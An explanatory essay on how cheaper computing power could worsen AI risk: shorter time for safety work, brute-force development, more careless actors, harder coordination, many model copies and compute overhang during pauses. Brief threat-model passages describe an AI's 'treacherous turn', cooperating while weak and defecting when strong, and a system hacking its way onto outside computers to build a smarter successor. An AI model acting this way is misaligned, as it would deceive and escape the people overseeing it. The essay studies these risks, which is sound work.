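# Cheap computation and AI risk

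## Why cheaper computation could make other AI risks worse

Writers on AI risk treat cheap computation as a danger because it may lead to other dangers. The price of computing power affects who can build advanced AI and how soon. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted a list of such dangers, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, on the forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo later joined as coauthor to maintain it. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that, if none of its entries came true, most of the existential risk from AI (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) would be gone. The last entry in the original version reads: "Computational resources being too cheap, leading to one or more of the above."

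The second half of that sentence makes cheap computation a cause of the other entries. Dai remarked underneath that "some of the items are subcategories or causes of others" and suggested that somebody might eventually turn the list into a graph. Dai did not argue for the entry or say how cheap is too cheap. Most of other people's arguments for it go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

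### What computing power does in AI

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding examples to a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing the parameters slightly each time so that the network's predictions improve. Each change takes arithmetic, usually measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps by a chip. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. The computing power used for training or inference is called compute.

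As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25, the scale of a large training run. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

The cost of training is the number of operations divided by the number a dollar buys. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for two dollars an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations, and the run above costs about $14 million in chip time, excluding staff and failed experiments. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in 29 days. The cost falls if hardware improves so that a dollar buys more operations (better price-performance), or if researchers find methods that reach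 the same result in fewer operations (better algorithmic efficiency). The older arguments are mostly about hardware and Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

The frontier consists of the most capable models at any given time. When computation gets cheaper, a company at the frontier can train a larger model for the same money, and a company well behind it can build a model it could not previously afford.

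### Less time for safety work

In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom considers whether faster progress in hardware would be good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, his first point is that better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, because expensive projects become affordable earlier. Research on how to make such a machine safe depends largely on people having ideas, which better hardware does not obviously speed up, so there are fewer years to do it. This leads to the first risk on Dai's list, insufficient time or resources for AI safety.

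If cheap computation brings dangerous AI sooner, the number of years lost may overstate how much safety research is lost. Much current safety research consists of experiments on large models, which nobody could have run when Bostrom was writing, so hardware progress has also given researchers something to study. A year of work with a capable model may be worth several without one. The argument holds only if cheap computation brings the danger forward faster than it improves the research, and Bostrom's reasoning doesn't settle whether it does.

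*Superintelligence 27* also reports a conversation with Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom was probably right overall but disputed two of the supporting arguments, one of them about the value of waiting. Bostrom judges the dangers that accumulate while humanity stays in its present condition to be small compared with the danger of the transition to machine intelligence. Amodei doubted this because of the "Great Filter". There are about 10^22 detectable stars and no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so there must be at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation that almost nothing gets past. If that step lies in humanity's future, AI is a poor candidate for it, since an AI that overran its makers and colonised space would be as visible as the makers would have been. The filter would more likely be something that comes before AI, and a slower arrival of AI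 would then expose humanity to it for longer.

Readers in the group replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading into space, leaving nothing for us to see, and that the hard step could just as well lie in the past, for example at the origin of life. The Great Filter gives some reason to worry about other risks, but it is a weak reason to welcome faster chips.

Amodei's other objection has held up better. Bostrom conceded that hardware had done a lot of good, including the internet, without which there would hardly be a community of people studying AI risk. But he thought existing hardware was "already good enough for a great many applications" that help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei replied that people could have said the same of machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s, and would have been wrong. A decade later his point looks fair, because language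 models, which many people now use to write and think problems through, run on chips that did not exist when Bostrom's book came out.

Slower progress would also harm people. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments might hold back chip production, concedes that doing so would probably keep the price of processing power from falling below some level, and that this would first hurt the market for cheap embedded processors and buyers in poorer countries. Lost economic growth also leads to deaths. Bostrom judges more hardware undesirable from what philosophers call the impersonal perspective, which gives full weight to people who do not exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to prefer faster progress, because many of them will die of diseases that advanced technology might cure.

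### Brute force in place of understanding

Yudkowsky suggests that better hardware also lowers the minimum level of understanding needed to build AI, and he proposes thinking in terms of that minimum instead of a minimum amount of hardware. The level should fall for two reasons. A faster computer can search a larger space of possible programs, and it can run less efficient ones, so a larger share of that space is suitable. *Superintelligence 27* depicts the trade-off as a set of curves, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that would play Go equally well. At the extreme, natural selection produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error, with no understanding.

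Yudkowsky worries that extra computing power makes it easier to build an AI that functions, with no obvious reason why it should make it easier to build one that is "Friendly", his word for an AI that reliably wants what is good for people. A researcher who fails at both does no harm. The danger is an AI that works but isn't Friendly, and cheap hardware makes that outcome more likely. Earlier in the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a catastrophe in which researchers build an AI by adding one working algorithm after another, without a deep understanding of how the whole thing works, yet believe it will be friendly. Their ignorance would be survivable if they recognized it, but their mistaken confidence makes it deadly. This would worsen several of the risks on Dai's list, including misspecified or incorrectly learned goals and the possibility that the most competitive type of AI is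 too hard to align, that is, to give the aims its makers intend.

Today's language models fit the description of the product fairly well. Their developers choose a network design and a training objective, but they don't program the abilities that training produces, and researchers can explain only part of what goes on inside a large model. By contrast, Yudkowsky's own employer, the Singularity Institute, suspected in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that AI was primarily a software problem that would need new insight and that Moore's law would not solve. There have been new insights since then, but much of the progress has come from doing similar things on a much larger scale.

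The part of the argument about price fits less well. Poorly understood models came out of some of the most expensive training runs ever attempted, not from amateurs using cheap computers. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, while ordinary hardware took between eighteen months and two years to double in power. At the faster rate, compute doubles six times in 21 months, a 64-fold increase. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about two, and bigger budgets and chips better suited to the job account for the remaining factor of about 32.

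So developers could get by without understanding their methods because they had a lot of compute, and low prices are only one way to get it. A rich company can also buy a lot at high prices. Price still mattered, though, because if hardware had been a thousand times more expensive, the $14 million run described above would have cost $14 billion, and few boards would have risked that much on a method nobody could explain.

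Yudkowsky's claim that compute does not help make AI friendly also looks too strong now. Developers use compute for training models to follow instructions, testing them for dangerous behaviour and tracing what happens inside them. It is unclear whether this use of compute is keeping pace with the growth in the models' abilities.

### Smaller and less careful projects

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also worries that plentiful hardware lets small projects compete with large ones. If building a dangerous AI takes a national laboratory's budget, only a few organisations can do it. Once the price drops far enough, small projects can too, and Bostrom expects them to care less about safety. Yudkowsky imagines a responsible international consortium that develops molecular nanotechnology and manages all of its direct dangers, but lets the resulting computers spread because they seem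 harmless. Somebody then uses one to brute-force an unfriendly AI. In the same chapter, he offers a mock version of Moore's law, in which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every eighteen months.

Bostrom's premise that small projects would be less careful is plausible, but it is the weakest part of the case. A small group has less to spend on testing and less of a reputation to lose, but money does not guarantee caution. Yudkowsky's later example of a careless developer was Facebook's AI research group, which belonged to one of the richest companies in the world. A sounder version of the argument doesn't depend on the size of projects. If there are more projects, the least careful of them will probably be less careful than before, which raises the overall risk when a single failure is enough to cause a global disaster.

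Two additions to Dai's list from August 2021 describe where this could lead. Both use Bostrom's phrase "vulnerable world" for a world in which some technology makes devastation likely unless governance improves a great deal. In the first, narrow AI (a system good at one kind of task) enables many people to destroy the world, for example through research tools that make weapons of mass destruction far cheaper to develop. In the second, many powerful actors are both able and motivated to do civilisation-wide damage. Neither scenario requires an AI that escapes human control. Cheap inference matters here as much as cheap training, since a person who has a dangerous tool only needs to run it.

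Expensive compute carries risks too. Dai and later contributors listed concentration of power among the people who oversee AI, and control of AI by a group with a narrow range of values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This conflicts with Bostrom's concern less than it first seems to, because a government can use a frontier model through a company that watches for misuse and can cut off a customer, whereas cheap compute lets people build or run a model with nobody watching. Still, if only two or three organisations could afford advanced AI, the world would be safe only if those organisations were trustworthy.

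### More parties to any agreement

Suppose the leading developers believed they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, but did not yet know how to make it safe. It would be sensible for them all to wait. While such a project takes a huge amount of compute, only the few groups that can afford it have to agree to wait. As the cost falls, more groups can afford it, and more have to agree. This worsens the second problem on Dai's list, insufficient global coordination, which Dai describes as a cause of insufficient time for safety.

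The number of parties matters so much because the agreement may have to be unanimous. Yudkowsky distinguishes strategies that work if most people cooperate from strategies that need everyone to cooperate, and argues that relying on a majority is hopeless where one defector can cause a global catastrophe. If each party independently had a 99% chance of keeping the agreement in a given year, the chance that all of them kept it would be 95% for five parties and 37% for a hundred.

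Yudkowsky made the point more sharply in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. The essay predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Over time, weaker and weaker actors will gain the same ability with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the strong actors hold back together, they will only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. The two years and the five actors are Yudkowsky's guesses, for which the essay offers no data.

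The argument depends on cost being what keeps people from building AGI. If an ordinary cloud-computing account could already run an AGI and only the right program were missing, cheaper chips wouldn't enable anyone new to build one, and the program would be what needed guarding. Yudkowsky believed something close to this in 2008, writing that only missing knowledge separated humanity from the danger, unlike nuclear weapons, for which a country needs large and visible plants. Eight years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that no reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers. Frontier AI has since become more like nuclear weapons in this respect, because training now takes place in buildings full of specialised chips that are about as hard to overlook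 as a uranium enrichment plant. This is why some governments and researchers see the chips as a point of control, but controlling them becomes less effective if the cost of a given capability keeps falling.

Other trends could make agreement easier over time. The danger was a fringe concern in the 2000s, but by the time MIRI put the essay on its site, hundreds of scientists had endorsed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A party that believes it would die along with everyone else has less reason to cheat. Better computer security would also help, because a company that pauses could worry less about a rival stealing its work. Better monitoring would let each side check on the others, although methods of evading it may improve just as fast.

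Delaying AGI can still be useful even if somebody will eventually build it. While there are few serious developers, persuading one of them to slow down might gain a year or more for safety research. The case for acting early and Yudkowsky's pessimism both assume that there will be more developers to persuade later.

### More hardware for the AI itself

Cheap computation would still matter after someone had built a dangerous AI, because the chips that train a model can also run many copies of it. The ten thousand chips in the example above perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. The trained model uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so in theory the cluster could produce 20 million tokens per second, enough for two million copies each writing ten tokens per second. The true number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently in inference than in training. But each time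 the price of an operation halved, the same money would pay for twice as many copies.

Copies of an AI system could do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI systems can fully automate this research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress will become much faster than today. Better AI would then do better research and produce still better AI, but each further improvement would take more effort because the easy discoveries are made first. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on which effect was stronger.

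*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) argues that control could pass from people to machines quite abruptly, partly because of self-improvement and partly because of "computing overhang", a large stock of existing computers. More processing power can also let a single system think faster. *Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligences* points out that speed matters most in a crisis, when the outcome may depend on quick decisions.

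*Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's view that a faster transition leaves people less opportunity to respond while it is happening, and that plentiful hardware makes it harder to limit how much computing power an AI can reach. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky counts among the dangerous thresholds a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. The more computing power there is in the world, and the more poorly defended it is, the more such a system would gain. On Dai's list, this leads to the intelligence explosion mentioned in the first entry and to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

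The effect of extra hardware on an AI's intelligence is uncertain. Yudkowsky considers a prototype whose success attracts $100 million and a thousand times as much computing power. He doubts that the result would be anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but he also distrusts that doubt. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with six times the prefrontal cortex, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do.

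Bostrom sees one advantage in a fast transition. It raises the chance of a "singleton", a single power able to settle the world's most important questions, because the first project to succeed would pull far ahead before anyone could catch up. A singleton could end racing and prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Whether that is a gain depends on who or what the singleton is, and a transition too fast for others to respond to would also leave them no time to correct a bad outcome.

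## How fast the cost of a given capability falls, and who gains

Writers who call computation cheap may mean any of three prices: the price of a new chip relative to the work it does, the hourly rent of a chip, or the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability. These can move in different directions. In November 2026, chip rents rose while the average price customers paid to use AI models fell by more than a third. The worry about small and careless projects depends mainly on the cost of a capability, which has generally fallen much faster than the price of hardware.

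### Chips, rents and capabilities

New chips do more work per dollar than old ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the price-performance of processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. That is a factor of 1.4 a year, or 32 in a decade. Specialised features, such as arithmetic with fewer digits, contributed up to another factor of ten.

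Rents also depend on current demand for chips. For NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). H100 rents were rising in late November, although ageing chips normally get cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour, about three and a half times the October figure for an H100. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different measures, but it suggests that a B200 would have to do more than about three and a half times as much work per hour to lower a customer's cost per operation.

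The cost of a fixed capability also falls because methods improve. In 2017, training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Hardware improvement, at a doubling every two years, explains a factor of four. Researchers also halved the compute needed for the task about every nine months, which explains another factor of about 40. Together, these two improvements account for most of the fall.

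Prices for using finished models can fall even while rents rise. Customers paid for 79% more tokens in November than in October, but the average price fell 39%, so spending grew only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some customers may have moved to smaller models, so the average price doesn't measure the cost of a fixed capability.

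### Why the biggest spenders come first

Pilz and colleagues put hardware and algorithms into one formula. A developer invests i dollars in training. A function f_h turns the dollars into operations, and a second function f_a turns the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, and so does their combination, called compute efficiency. A developer who spends the same sum every year therefore gets a better model each time (the performance effect), and one who only wants last year's performance can pay less for it (the access effect).

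At any given time, the developer with the largest budget still gets the best model. If a dangerous ability appears above some level of performance, that developer will usually reach the level first. Companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the developer with the largest budget is far beyond it.

Suppose one developer spends R times as much as another, and a dollar buys g times as much each year. The formula implies that the poorer developer reaches the richer one's present capability after roughly ln R / ln g years. If g is six, a developer with a tenth of the budget is about 15 months behind, and one with a thousandth is almost four years behind.

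This assumes that budgets stay the same and that everyone has the same methods. In practice the leaders' lead widens, because their budgets have grown much faster than everyone else's and they keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no details of GPT-4. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably get them earlier and at a lower cost than anyone else, which adds to their lead.

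Other factors reduce the advantage of a larger budget. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains almost nothing. People can also avoid the cost of training a model by stealing its parameters, or by downloading them if the developer publishes them.

Large investors may not be the first to develop specialised tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools, which a university laboratory could afford to train, could help someone design a biological weapon.

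### Repeating a large training run

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast algorithms for general-purpose models are improving. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

score = k × ln(operations) + b

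The slope k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The two were separated by estimating k within groups of Meta's Llama models that differ in size but share the same methods. The average estimate of k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of about six a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

A training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the run described in the previous section, takes 69 million H100-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The chip time costs about $190 million at $2.74 an hour, or about $245 million at the advertised rate of $3.53. If rents stay at $2.74 and the required compute falls sixfold a year, the same capability costs about $32 million after one year, $5.3 million after two and $0.9 million after three.

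A small change in the slope greatly affects the result. The yearly gain is fourfold if k is taken only from Llama 2 and twentyfold if it is taken only from Llama 3.1.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | $48 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Sixfold | $32 million | $5.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Twentyfold | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $24,000 |

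Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure, though they found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. So the million-dollar figure after three years is an illustration, not a forecast. It also leaves out spending on salaries, failed experiments and data collection, which may not fall nearly as fast.

### Whether small builders gain as much

The calculation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails. An earlier study, on which Ho also worked, had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute each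 needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of ten.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from methods whose benefit grows with scale. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, including a factor of 352 from the switch to Transformers. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the gain over about a decade may have been twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain from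 hardware.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the researchers extrapolated the trends far beyond the models they trained, and they tested no methods from after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation, that AI researchers may have favoured methods that help at large scale because their budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that help small models.

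The finding weakens the worked example less than it seems to, because after three years of sixfold yearly gains the run would still take 4.6 × 10^23 operations, tens of millions of times more than the small runs that gained so little. The choice of starting point is a more serious problem. A series of ever larger Transformers looks increasingly efficient compared with an LSTM, but may show no progress compared with an earlier Transformer. Reproducing today's model more cheaply requires methods better than today's. The sixfold estimate partly avoids this problem, because the Llama models behind it are already Transformers. If the yearly gain were only 2.1-fold, the average that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, the $190 million run would still cost about $21 million after three years, which thousands of companies could afford but most individuals could not.

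### Whether the lead lasts

Even if large developers gain more, their lead may shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute, C, grows about fourfold a year and the large developer's about fourteenfold.

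They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss follows a power law:

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−0.155)

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the rest, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The gap between the two developers grows at first, then shrinks as both approach L₀. With these numbers, the gap is widest a little over three years after the time when $1,000 was enough for a frontier model. With an older estimate of the exponent, it is widest after about ten years.

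A small difference in loss can still matter a lot, as all three acknowledged in a later paper with two more coauthors, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They show that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

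If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, while a model that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. A difference of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the second model handle tasks ten times as long. By contrast, someone who only wants to beat a human at chess gains nothing from a large computer. Chess programs on large computers keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

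Whether a danger spreads therefore depends on what the dangerous task requires. If a model only needs to be good enough to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, then small developers will eventually have such a model, and the leaders having a better one won't help much. If an attacker has to outwit a defender who also uses AI, being ahead still matters. I expect most of the worst cases to involve some of both, but we can't work out how much from the mathematics.

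### Running a model that someone else has built

Most people who use AI have never trained a model and don't need to. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations to train. A home computer performing 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 500 years to train it, but a good gaming computer can run the finished model.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how far models that run on a top gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500, lag behind the frontier. With parameters compressed to four bits each, the GPU's memory could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. The researchers compared the best scores of models within that limit with the best scores of any model. The smaller models lagged by 6 to 7.5 months on three measures and by about 12 months on a fourth, based on which answers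 people prefer. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests and because long chains of reasoning take up memory, leaving less room for the model.

The lag is shorter for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no frontier model was clearly better. This method favors open models, because one that scores a little lower can still count as having caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not release all of their best models.

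This is faster than the formula for the delay implies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. It puts Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 5.8 × 10^24, which would cost about $11 million at the October rent. With an eleventh of the compute and sixfold yearly efficiency gains, Moonshot should have needed about 16 months to catch up. Its model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148 against 150. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the real difference in compute may be smaller. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and so benefit from compute that somebody else paid for.

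The cost of running a model also falls faster than the cost of training one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, based on the slowest of several measured declines in price. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. A user on a small budget therefore catches up with the frontier much sooner than a developer on a small budget, if someone releases the larger model or sells access to it.

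A few companies' decisions about releasing their models may affect misuse more than the price of training does. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer cannot recall them. If every company kept its best models private, someone without a large budget would have to wait for training to become affordable, or steal a model.

### Defending with a stronger model

Large investors could use their lead to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company with a stronger model could find weaknesses in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, or detect disinformation automatically. Even if the models were equally good, a company with more compute than an attacker could search more software by running more copies of its model or running them faster.

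Such a defence has to work within the lag. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, defenders have about that long between discovering a dangerous ability and its appearance in a model that anyone can download. That may be enough time to fix a popular web browser, which updates itself, but probably not hospital equipment or power stations, whose owners may take years to replace old software. Keeping a model private gives defenders more time only if its developer looks for dangerous abilities and tells the people who need to act.

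Defence looks harder in biology. A very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one, and any cure would still need testing, manufacture and distribution. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may depend on different abilities, such as finding a flaw and writing a repair, so a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the other. A stronger model gives defenders a real advantage when they can apply a solution as soon as they find it, which is possible with some software but rarely in medicine.

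## Compute overhang and sudden jumps in capability

As computation gets cheaper, a capability usually spreads over months or years. Progress could come much more suddenly if a lot of computing power were already available when an obstacle, such as missing software or a legal limit, disappeared. Writers on AI call that computing power a compute overhang or hardware overhang.

People disagree about what counts as a compute overhang. *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes asking some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting several answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The paper argues that this definition is useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim means nothing until somebody specifies the methods.

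Three other uses of the term matter more for risk. The oldest refers to a situation in which chips are already plentiful when someone writes the software for powerful AI, so many copies can run at once. In debates about pausing AI development, the overhang is the ability to train much larger models as soon as the pause ends. The term can also mean how much more capability a better design would get from the compute that trained the first powerful AI.

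### Many copies at once

*Why We Need Friendly AI*, which Bostrom wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, describes the oldest scenario, in which Moore's law continues while the software for general intelligence proves extremely hard to write. By the time somebody succeeds, computing power is so cheap that copies of the AI soon outnumber people, and they may think thousands or millions of times faster. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

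Today's language models fit neither description well, because the first copy is very expensive and further copies are cheap.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is enough to train a model of two trillion parameters on 29 trillion tokens. A copy of that model writing ten tokens per second needs 4 × 10^13 operations per second. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 per second, so it can run a million copies, or 100,000 if the chips are only a tenth as efficient at inference. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) gives a similar estimate of millions of copies.

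The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. If developers train a model on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy writes r tokens per second, then

copies = 3D / (T × r)

The factor of 3 comes in because training takes three times as many operations per token as inference. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the number of copies tends to grow with model size.

According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, a single training run could produce an ability that nobody had before, and anyone with the model's parameters could then run many copies. Developers would get some warning if they tested unfinished versions of the model during the 100 days of training. A million copies can't replace a million people, however, if the model can't do the work or if every copy makes the same mistake.

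### Better designs on the same chips

The copies might then improve AI itself. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes this kind of overhang as the difference in intelligence between the first AGI and a more efficient design trained with the same compute.

Suppose the copies found a design that needed a hundredth as much compute to train. The cluster could then repeat its 100-day training run in a day, or spend another 100 days on a run equivalent to one with a hundred times the compute under the old design. At the sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, human researchers would take about two and a half years to make the same gain. If the copies made it in two months, capabilities could jump without any new chips.

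Nobody knows how much improvement is possible. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person only as much as a large light bulb. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement in running a model, because a data centre runs many copies. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 chips above would draw up to 70 megawatts. Divided among a million copies, that is 70 watts each, compared with about 100 watts for a person.

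Training looks much more wasteful than inference. The 100-day run would use 168 million kilowatt-hours, almost ten thousand times what a person uses in the first twenty years of life. The comparison is loose, because the model is trained on far more text than any person reads and because much of the brain's design had already evolved. Still, it suggests that a better design could save much more energy in training than in inference.

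### What builds up during a pause

Suppose governments stop developers from training more capable models for three years and then let them resume. If price-performance keeps doubling every two years, a dollar will buy 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as many operations at the end. If algorithms also keep improving sixfold a year, each operation will accomplish 6^3, or 216, times as much. Together, these gains would make a dollar of computation about 610 times as effective. How much of that increase arrives suddenly depends on which activities the governments stop.

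| What stops for three years | What continues | Unused gain per dollar at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training any more capable model | Work on chips and algorithms | About 610-fold |
| Training runs above a fixed number of operations | Work on chips and algorithms, and smaller runs | 2.8-fold |
| Training more capable models and work on algorithms | Work on chips | 2.8-fold |
| All of these and work on chips | Nothing | None |

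A limit on the number of operations used to train a model creates much less overhang than a ban on more capable models, because developers can still use better algorithms in the models they are allowed to train. Capabilities therefore keep rising during the pause, which makes the jump at the end smaller but also means that the pause slows progress less.

The factor of 216 is probably too high for any of these policies. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to methods that help more at larger scale, and researchers who can't do large runs may not discover the next such methods.

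Larger budgets could add to the jump. A reader of the August 2023 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that a three-year pause would end with training runs effectively 32,000 times larger, multiplying factors of 64 for hardware, 64 for algorithms and 8 for spending. The hardware figure assumes a new graphics card every year, each four times as good as the last, but NVIDIA has released a new generation about every two years. A hardware factor of 2.8 would reduce the total to about 1,400, still an enormous jump.

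### The case for moving early

If a pause leads to a jump, it may be safer to keep going. Safety researchers would have more time to study each generation of models, and society would have more time to adapt. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wanted to release less powerful systems first, so that people could learn from them and governments could regulate them while the stakes were low. As quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay favours an early AGI followed by slow improvement, partly because an early start would mean "less of a compute overhang."

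Readers in that discussion disagreed about what this meant. One thought that if everybody stopped work for ten years, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, which would make copies cheap and control difficult. Another objected that companies in 2023 could still have used far more compute than they did, so an early AGI would have had a lot of room to scale up.

Later events support the objection. The world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and May 2026, according to Steve Newman's essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026). Newman also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would mean growth of only about 170 times over that period, so growth must have been faster earlier or one of the figures is rough. Even at the slower rate, AGI developed in 2023 would not have been short of chips for long.

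Altman has also helped to enlarge the overhang. After he tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the conflict in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Lovely later wrote, in a comment on LessWrong's copy of the article, that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The fundraising and the deals are a good reason to doubt Altman's commitment to the argument, though the argument could still be right.

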